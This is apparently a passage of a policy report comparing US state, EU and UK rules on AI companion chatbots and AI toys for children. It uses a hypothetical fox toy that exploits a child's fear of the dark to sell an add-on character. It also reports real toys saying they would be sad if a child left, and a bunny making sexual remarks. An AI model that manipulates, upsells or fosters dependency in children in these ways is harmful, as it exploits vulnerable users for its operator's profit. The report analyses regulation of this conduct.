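Industry groups objected to the bill's scope. The Business Council of New York State said in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, warned that companies might restrict tutoring and homework help. The concern has some merit, since an app that introduces itself as a child's maths tutor could be claiming a professional relationship, though it could still teach fractions without that introduction. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted the rules to stop at age 13, which would have left out teenagers such as Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Sepe (2026), in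 *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, explains that the association wanted to avoid restricting teenagers' access to information.

The January version of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) would have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me" and allowed injured users to sue. Lawmakers dropped both provisions but made the rule on flattery stricter. The final version bars all flattery, instead of only flattery that takes priority over the user's safety.

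### Fines, data and trained models

Only the Attorney General can enforce the October law. The office can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per reply, per child or per product. It applies if a barred feature appears "at any point" in an interaction, and it has no equivalent of California's "reasonable measures" standard. Suppose 100,000 children say goodbye to an app once a day and it tells 1% of them that it will be sad. If each of those replies is a violation, the maximum penalty is 1,000 × $25,000, or $25 million a day. A court is unlikely to impose that on a company that had tested its product carefully, but the law doesn't make careful testing a defence, so the company would be relying on the discretion of the Attorney General and the judge.

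The Attorney General can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of "any algorithm" trained on it. COPPA lets a toy maker delete children's recordings and keep the model it trained on them, but under New York's law a court could order the model destroyed too. That threat may deter some companies more than the penalty, since even a large fine may be worth paying if they can keep using the model.

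Much depends on which data a court considers unlawfully obtained, since the law mostly restricts what chatbots say, not what companies collect. A child's answer to a barred question is the most likely to qualify. If a character asks her out of the blue whether she feels lonely and she says yes, the company has her answer only because it broke the law. The state would also need training records to connect that answer to a particular model. The company could cheaply replace a small reward model with one trained without that data, but replacing a large language model would be expensive.

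### Two bans on AI toys

California's ban, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), and New York's, set out in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Chatbot Toys* (2026), both keep new AI toys out of shops but let children keep the ones they already have. The bans differ in whom they protect and who can go to court.

| | California, SB 867 | New York, S.9408A/A.11144B |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Should start on 1 January 2027; ends on 1 January 2031 | 22 February 2027 to February 2032 |
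| Toy | Physical product designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16 | Product intended for play by children aged 12 or under |
| Chatbot | Can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Simulates a sustained relationship |
| Exemptions | Business tools, limited video game bots, some voice-command speakers | Business and technical tools |
| Barred | Making, selling, exchanging, or holding for sale | The same, and distributing |
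| Who can sue | Anyone the violation injures | The Attorney General |
| Amount | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day per violation |

New York's ban starts on the ninetieth day after signing and expires five years later. Hughes (2026) points out in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* that this was too late for Christmas 2026. Toys that families buy before the ban will keep talking, but the October law will apply to what they say, so they will not be allowed to call themselves a child's best friend.

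Both bans cover anyone who sells such a toy, so they include online sales without mentioning them. Hughes reports that New York's applies to online and physical shops alike. But New York's enforcement clause is narrower than its prohibition. The Attorney General may sue an "operator", meaning a business that operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. A maker in Shenzhen fits that description but may have no assets in New York to seize. An online marketplace is easier to reach, but it could argue that it sold the toy without operating or providing the chatbot.

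In California, the person injured by a violation would bring the lawsuit, and few parents would go to court over a $99 rabbit. But plaintiffs who won could recover lawyers' fees on top of the $1,000 minimum, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). If 5,000 buyers could each show an injury, a class action would be worth at least $5 million. This may explain why the Civil Justice Association of California and the California Retailers Association opposed the bill.

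### A plush toy, a smart speaker and an app

Suppose a company sells Pip, the imaginary best friend who feels sad when playtime ends, in three forms.

Both bans cover the first product, a plush toy for 6-year-olds that remembers what a child told it. The company might try to avoid them by removing the toy's memory, since California's definition covers only chatbots that can sustain a relationship across several interactions. New York's ban uses the definition in the state's 2025 companion law, which describes a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted emotional questions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. A version of Pip that forgot everything and only answered questions might fall outside both bans. It could still tell a child that it would be sad if she left, as the Miko 3, which also lacks memory, told a researcher, but in New York the October law would forbid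 that reply.

The second Pip speaks through an ordinary smart speaker in the kitchen. California exempts voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response, so Pip would lose the exemption. Losing it wouldn't make the speaker illegal, because a speaker sold to the whole household isn't a toy. If the company gave it rabbit ears and sold it for children's bedrooms, it would probably count as a toy. Both states' rules on what chatbots say could apply to the kitchen version, although its maker might argue that California's don't.

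Pip can stay on sale in both states as a tablet app. California's ban covers physical products, and New York's takes its definition of a toy from federal product safety law, a definition that an app does not easily fit. The app would have to leave out the features New York bars and, from July 2027, comply with Adam's Law. A parent could prop the tablet behind a silent plush Pip and recreate most of what the bans prohibit. If the company sold the two as a set, a prosecutor could argue that the chatbot was "integrated with" the toy, in the words of New York's ban.

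The bans therefore depend more on a product's physical form than on its purpose. A plush tutor that remembers which words a child finds hard could be illegal, even though an on-screen character built to prolong conversation is legal if it stays within the limits on what it may say.

### The case for a pause

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 867, argues that safety rules for this technology are at an early stage and that a pause would let them catch up. There is no agreed test that a talking toy must pass before it reaches a child. Research is also limited, since the seven studies in the scoping review of AI toys all predate the current language models. Some users are 3 years old and can't read a label, recognise a sales pitch or report what the toy said.

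These conditions make caution more reasonable than it would be for teenagers' apps. If the toys turn out to be harmless, the ban will have kept most children from a plaything for a few years, but early attachment to a commercial character might do lasting damage. Supporters of the ban included the American Academy of Pediatrics in California and the state's Public Interest Research Group.

In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes described his bill as a pause "so experts can study the impact on kids". His original version would have required a study, within four years, of the toys' educational value, their risks to children's development and how well parental controls work, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09408* (2026). The final text drops that requirement, although the New York State Senate's announcement of the amended bill's passage, *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot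 Toys Passes State Senate*, still described an interagency task force that would carry out a study. California's temporary ban doesn't require any research either.

### The case against

A ban applies to a toy maker however careful it is. A company could reward its companion for helping children learn, keep its sales staff away from the prompts, and pass 3,000 tests of how the companion responds to goodbyes, and the toy would still be illegal. The company therefore has little reason to spend money on these safeguards before 2031, unless it can sell the toy elsewhere.

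The bans may deprive children of some benefits. For example, a patient robot might help a child who is embarrassed to read aloud. The bans may also make it harder to study these benefits, because neither has an exception for research. California prohibits anyone from making a toy with a companion chatbot, which on a plain reading includes a university that builds ten for a study. New York prohibits distributing such toys, and a court would have to decide whether lending one to a family counts as distribution.

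Companies also face different rules in different states. LaCasse counts 12 states that had passed chatbot safety laws by July 2026. According to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*, the age limit for AI toys is 12 in New York and 15 in California, while a Maryland bill to regulate them died. Ambrose, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, warned about this patchwork.

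Finally, children who can't have an AI toy may use a general chatbot that wasn't designed for them. A 10-year-old can borrow a parent's phone and open one.

Supporters of the bans can answer that last objection fairly well. A 4-year-old is much less likely than a 10-year-old to move to ChatGPT, and she doesn't take a phone to bed as she would a toy bear. Children her age are also the ones these toys' makers are targeting. Both states also regulate what chatbots on phones may say. This answer works better for New York's limit of 12 than for California's, because a 15-year-old has probably been using general chatbots for years.

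Opponents have a good answer to the argument about missing standards, which is that lawmakers could have banned each toy until it passed an independent test, rather than banning them all until a set date. Companies would then have had a reason to pay for the test and compete to pass it. Supporters might reply that no such test existed and that toys were already in the shops. That justifies a temporary ban, but not the failure to commission a test while the ban lasts.

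### Before the bans end

The bans expire on fixed dates, and the law doesn't require anything to be in place first. The same toys could return the next day even if nobody has learned anything in the meantime.

Before AI toys could safely return to the market, somebody would have to write a test with a published pass mark. Hughes notes that the toys' safety limits weakened as conversations went on, so the test should include long conversations. It should also cover goodbyes, requests for secrecy and questions about what to buy. Testers would need the operator's prompts, reward signals and commercial contracts. Because a toy's software changes after the sale, approval would have to lapse after a major update, and a regulator would need the power to switch off a toy that failed.

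The other requirement is evidence comparing children who have lived with such toys for months with children who haven't. A study funded in mid-2027, with six months to recruit families, two years to follow them and six months for analysis, would report in mid-2030. California would then have half a year to turn the results into rules, and New York about twenty months. Both legislatures would have to exempt the study from their bans before it could begin.

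## European Union and United Kingdom rules

Unlike California and New York, the European Union and the United Kingdom have not banned AI toys. Writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted that the EU had no law specifically about AI companions, although several general laws may apply to them. A toy maker has to check its product against separate laws on AI, advertising, data and product safety.

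Suppose a company with 30 employees and annual revenue of €2 million sells a plush fox for ages 5 to 9 in both markets. The fox costs €90, plus €10 a month. It remembers what a child tells it and suggests new characters, each of which gives the toy another voice and more stories for €12. A seven-year-old has told the fox that she is scared of the dark, and the company would like to sell her a character called Owl. The fox could say any of these lines:

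- "There's a new character called Owl."
- "You told me you're scared of the dark. Owl stays awake all night."
- "Ask your mum to get Owl!"

### What the AI Act requires a regulator to prove

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative AI and AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities. Each ban has several conditions, and a regulator has to prove all of them.

| Condition | Ban on manipulation | Ban on exploiting vulnerability |
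|---|---|---|
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation |
| Aim or result | Materially distorts behaviour | Materially distorts behaviour |
| Effect on the decision | Appreciably impairs an informed choice and leads to a decision the person would not otherwise have made | No separate condition |
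| Harm | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely, to a person or group | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely, to a person |

The second ban fits the fox's case better. The line about the dark uses a young child's fear to sell her something, and the regulator wouldn't have to show that she could otherwise have made an informed choice about Owl. It also wouldn't have to prove what the company intended, because the ban covers either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. This matters for a generative toy, whose model may have learned the line from sales data without anyone writing it. Under the manipulation ban, the company could at least argue that a technique nobody chose was not "purposefully" manipulative.

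The company's own A/B test could prove the effect. Suppose 30% of families buy Owl after the plain announcement and 45% after the line about the dark. That difference would be good evidence that the line changes what families buy, but the harm is much harder to prove. The extra spending averages

0.15 × €12 = €1.80 per child

and no family loses more than €12 on Owl. Across 20,000 children it comes to €36,000. A regulator could try to count this as harm to a group under the manipulation ban, but the ban on exploiting vulnerability mentions only harm to a person. A family that bought a new character every month would spend €144 in a year, which is annoying but probably not what a court would call significant harm.

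Psychological harm is a more promising argument. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a game that uses AI to personalise unpredictable rewards so that children play compulsively. To make a similar case against the fox, the regulator would need evidence that children had become distressed or dependent, and that the fox had caused this or was likely to. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* points out that many harms from companions happen in private conversations and affect users unevenly. It adds that a clinical study of these harms would cause the chatbot to be classified as a medical device, which keeps researchers from gathering the evidence regulators need.

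The maximum fine for breaking either ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, so the fox's maker could be fined at most €140,000.

The AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Mills (2026) confirms in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that the Act's transparency rules now apply. A seven-year-old may not realize she is talking to an AI even when an adult would, so the company should have the fox tell her in words she understands. But the fox could truthfully say "I'm a computer" and then try to sell her Owl. The duty doesn't require it to mention that the company earns money if she gets him.

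### "Ask your mum to get Owl!"

The third line is the easiest to challenge. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy a product or to persuade their parents to buy it for them. The directive blacklists this practice, so a regulator does not have to show that the child was misled, or that anyone bought Owl or was harmed. A parent's recording of the fox might be enough evidence if the authority counts a spoken suggestion from the company's own toy as an advertisement, which it probably would.

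The company can avoid the blacklist with wording like "Owl stays awake all night," which doesn't tell the girl to do anything. An authority would then have to challenge the line under the directive's more general rules, for example by showing that it was likely to distort the purchasing decisions of a typical member of a vulnerable group that the company could foresee. That is still easier than proving significant harm under the AI Act. The directive also prohibits companies from hiding the commercial purpose of what they say, so even the plain announcement could break this rule if the child took it for part of a story.

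Britain kept the ban on urging children to buy, which is now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court.

### Which services the advertising ban covers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) prohibits online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to assess someone's characteristics, such as their interests. Choosing Owl because the girl fears the dark would probably count as profiling, and a company selling a toy for ages 5 to 9 would struggle to deny knowing that its users are children.

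Even so, the ban would not cover the fox. It applies to online platforms, which store content for their users and spread it to the public, and a private conversation between a child and a toy involves neither. An app like Character.AI, where users publish characters for others, comes much closer to that definition. The fox's maker is also too small to be covered. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the DSA's general duty to protect minors' privacy, safety and security exempts micro and small enterprises. The same exemption applies to the advertising ban.

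### The girl's fear as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies of every size. If an AI companion's maker relies on consent to process a child's data, a parent must give that consent for any child below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. This resembles the American consent rules, but the GDPR also limits what the company may do with the data afterwards. If the company stored a child's fear so that the companion could comfort her, it needs a justification for using that information to sell her another product. A parent can also object to direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop using the child's data for it.

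The GDPR's preamble, quoted in Eurochild's *Joint Letter EP Digital Omnibus on AI February 2026* (2026), calls for specific protection when companies use children's data for marketing or to create profiles, because children may be "less aware of the risks, consequences and safeguards concerned". The preamble guides interpretation of the regulation and does not itself ban profiling children.

The limits on reuse also apply to training, so a company needs a legal basis to train a reward model on children's chats. It could claim a legitimate interest, but it would have to weigh that interest against the child's. 5Rights, a children's rights foundation, warns that a further proposal to change EU data law would make AI training a legitimate interest. The company could then have a stronger argument for training without asking a parent.

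#### The fine against Replika

In 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million under the GDPR. In February 2023 the Garante had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika had no age checks at the time, although Luka said the app was not for minors. Mills lists the grounds for the fine as inadequate age verification, an insufficient legal basis for processing users' emotional data, and a lack of transparency about how Luka used the data, particularly that of minors. The GDPR's maximum fine for the most serious violations is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

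The Garante could examine Replika's sign-up process and privacy policy without having to prove that the app had harmed a child or that Luka wanted users to become attached. This makes data law much easier to enforce than the AI Act's bans, but it also means that a company could fix every fault the Garante found and still make money from users' attachment. In January 2025 three American campaign organisations challenged Luka's sales practices directly, in a 67-page complaint to the Federal Trade Commission that accused the company of fake testimonials and manipulative sales tactics. The Italian fine does not confirm these allegations.

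The Italian case also shows that users can be hurt when a regulator acts after they have become attached to a companion. Replika restricted its romantic features in February 2023 under regulatory pressure, and users reported grief at the change in their companions. A child whose AI companion suddenly forgot her might feel similar grief, which is a reason to check such products before they go on sale.

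### Toy safety, from 2030

The EU requires companies to check toys before selling them, but the current rules were written in 2009, mostly to address physical and chemical hazards. A new regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will replace them on 1 August 2030. Manufacturers will then have to consider children's mental health when they assess a digital toy's safety. They will also have to give every toy a digital product passport showing that it complies.

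The rule on mental health could cover a toy fox that makes children anxious or dependent. Its maker would have to look for such effects before selling it, so a regulator wouldn't need to wait until a child was harmed. But because the rule is about risks to health, the company could truthfully report that it had found none if the fox persuaded a cheerful child to want Owl and her parents could easily afford him.

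Some AI toys will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. These requirements apply if the AI is either the toy itself or a safety component of it, and an outside body must assess the toy. 5Rights reports that EU lawmakers tried to remove toys from this category but kept them in. But the amendment they passed, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a safety component more narrowly, which may leave gaps. A language model that tells stories and recommends Owl may not be a safety component under any definition. The amendment also delays the high-risk requirements for AI in products such as toys until August 2028.

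National laws can apply in the meantime. Germany's network regulator banned the Cayla doll under a law on devices suited to recording people secretly. That law would apply to the fox only if it were such a device, regardless of what it sold.

### The proposed KIDS Act

The EU may soon regulate AI companions directly. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, presented on 17 September 2026, drew much of its attention for setting a minimum age of 15 for opening an account on certain social networks and video platforms without a parent. Article 14 of the proposal covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. According to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026), providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

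This comes closer to addressing a companion's purpose than any EU law now in force. A regulator could look at months of conversation together instead of searching for one forbidden reply. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely, tells her it missed her and encourages her to come back. Each message might be harmless, but the pattern could lead her to depend on the companion. The provider would have to assess such risks before release rather than wait for someone else to prove harm.

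Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Roeingh reads the text more narrowly, as covering design choices that turn companionship into dependency but not companionship itself. He also finds the definitions hard to apply, and thinks it is even harder to tell a 10-year-old's comfort from dependence. The fox's maker could argue that a girl who talks to it every night is as fond of it as another child is of an ordinary teddy bear.

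The proposal would also stop a companion from reusing a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it, for example after a child has mentioned suicidal thoughts. The fox could then no longer use what it had learned about the girl's fear of the dark, and the company would lose a selling point and its best pitch for Owl.

Two gaps would help the company. Article 14 does not expressly address how providers train their models, so the company could still train the fox's model by rewarding longer conversations if the toy did not seem likely to create dependency. Micro and small enterprises also would not have to monitor risks after release. Many toy makers are small, and dependency may take months to develop, so this exemption would remove the check most likely to detect it.

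### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which deals more directly with selling. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add new rules for digital products.

Article 12 would extend the ban on profiled advertising to minors beyond online platforms. The fox's maker could no longer use the girl's fear to choose an advertisement for Owl. Article 14 would turn off virtual currencies for minors unless a parent approved them, and require companies to show prices in real money. This would affect toys that sell coins or gems, but not a fox that charges €12.

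Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It does not require significant harm, so a regulator could challenge the line about the dark by showing how it works on children. A court would have to decide whether a toy's voice is part of an online interface. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of the proposal's ideas but leave open whether it can protect consumers dealing with AI agents.

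The Commission could investigate the most widespread violations itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. These powers might answer some of the criticism in the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, which attributes the failure of existing rules to slow and complicated enforcement. They would probably matter more for Meta than for a company with 30 employees.

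Both proposals use the term "addictive design", which has never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). Neither proposal is law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can still change both. The Digital Fairness Act would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

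### The Children's Code in Britain

The UK has its own version of the GDPR and a code of practice, the Children's Code, that explains how to apply it to children. The code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. It covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use, including connected toys, whatever the size of the company. The data regulator enforces it through data protection law, with fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

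The Code's main standard is that the best interests of the child should be a primary consideration when a company designs a service. The idea comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. The fox's maker may still try to earn money, but if its commercial interests conflict with a child's privacy, it should expect the child's privacy to prevail.

Profiling must be off by default unless the company has a compelling reason for it that takes account of the child's best interests. Selling Owl is unlikely to qualify. Remembering the girl's fear to comfort her might, though the company could instead ask a parent to turn the memory on. Under the Code, companies should also not use children's data in ways shown to be harmful to them, and this applies to features that use data to keep children engaged. A reward model trained on children's chats to prolong conversation clearly raises that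 concern.

The Code's rule on nudging prohibits only designs that encourage children to give unnecessary personal data or weaken their privacy settings. The rule would prevent the fox from offering the girl a gold star for telling it where she goes to school. It would still allow the fox to say that it would be sad if she left, because leaving a conversation has nothing to do with privacy settings.

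The Code also gives the regulator a way to investigate a toy's purpose. A company must write a data protection impact assessment, which describes what it does with the data, why, and with what risks to children, and the regulator can ask to see it. If the fox's maker used chats to increase playing time, it would have to say so in the assessment or risk being caught leaving it out. No such document exists for a toy that prolongs play without using personal data, for instance through a line in its system prompt.

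California copied much of the Code into a 2022 law, but a federal judge blocked that law in 2023 under the First Amendment, which does not bind British regulators.

### How far the Online Safety Act reaches

The Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates services where users share content with each other, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom, which enforces it, explained in 2024 that it covers chatbots on services where users can share what a chatbot produces or publish their own chatbots. Character.AI fits that description. If the fox only talks privately to one child, it falls outside that description, but it might count as a search service if it answered questions by searching several websites.

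Bringing every chatbot under the Act would protect children from illegal or dangerous material, but the Act's duties concern content and were not written to stop a toy from recommending Owl.

In June 2026 the UK government announced that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s. McStay argues in *Intimate Functionality* (2026) that this misjudges the danger, because most teenagers who have used an AI companion turn to ChatGPT as a confidant rather than to a romantic companion. The ban would also not cover an AI fox that calls itself a child's best friend.

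### The call to take AI toys off sale

British concern about AI toys grew after a plush bunny for ages 3 and up made sexual remarks, including some about bondage, when a campaign group asked it innocent questions that a young child might ask. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported on 6 November that the bunny was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. The campaigners said Amazon had removed the bunny and reprinted its children's Christmas catalogue without a page of AI toys. They also said the bunny had been off sale for only about 48 hours.

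On 20 November, campaigners delivered a letter to 10 Downing Street from 52 MPs and peers led by Baroness Finlay of Llandaff. The signatories asked the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, to use his existing powers to stop the sale of AI chatbot toys to children until the toys are proven safe, according to *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026). The government has said that it is "urgently investigating", but that statement was about the bunny and did not address their demand about all AI toys.

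In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that the UK government would examine whether toy safety rules needed to change because of AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Later that month another minister said that regulations from 2011 already required toys to be safe before sale, and that the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gave the government the powers to update those regulations (Parallel Parliament, *Toys and Games*, 2025). A call for evidence on toy safety, including AI toys, was open until 6 October, according to Government Technology's *Government launches call for evidence on AI toys*.

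The letter's demand depends on what "proven safe" means. If the government tested only for unsuitable content, the bunny would fail, but the fox could pass and keep telling frightened children about Owl.
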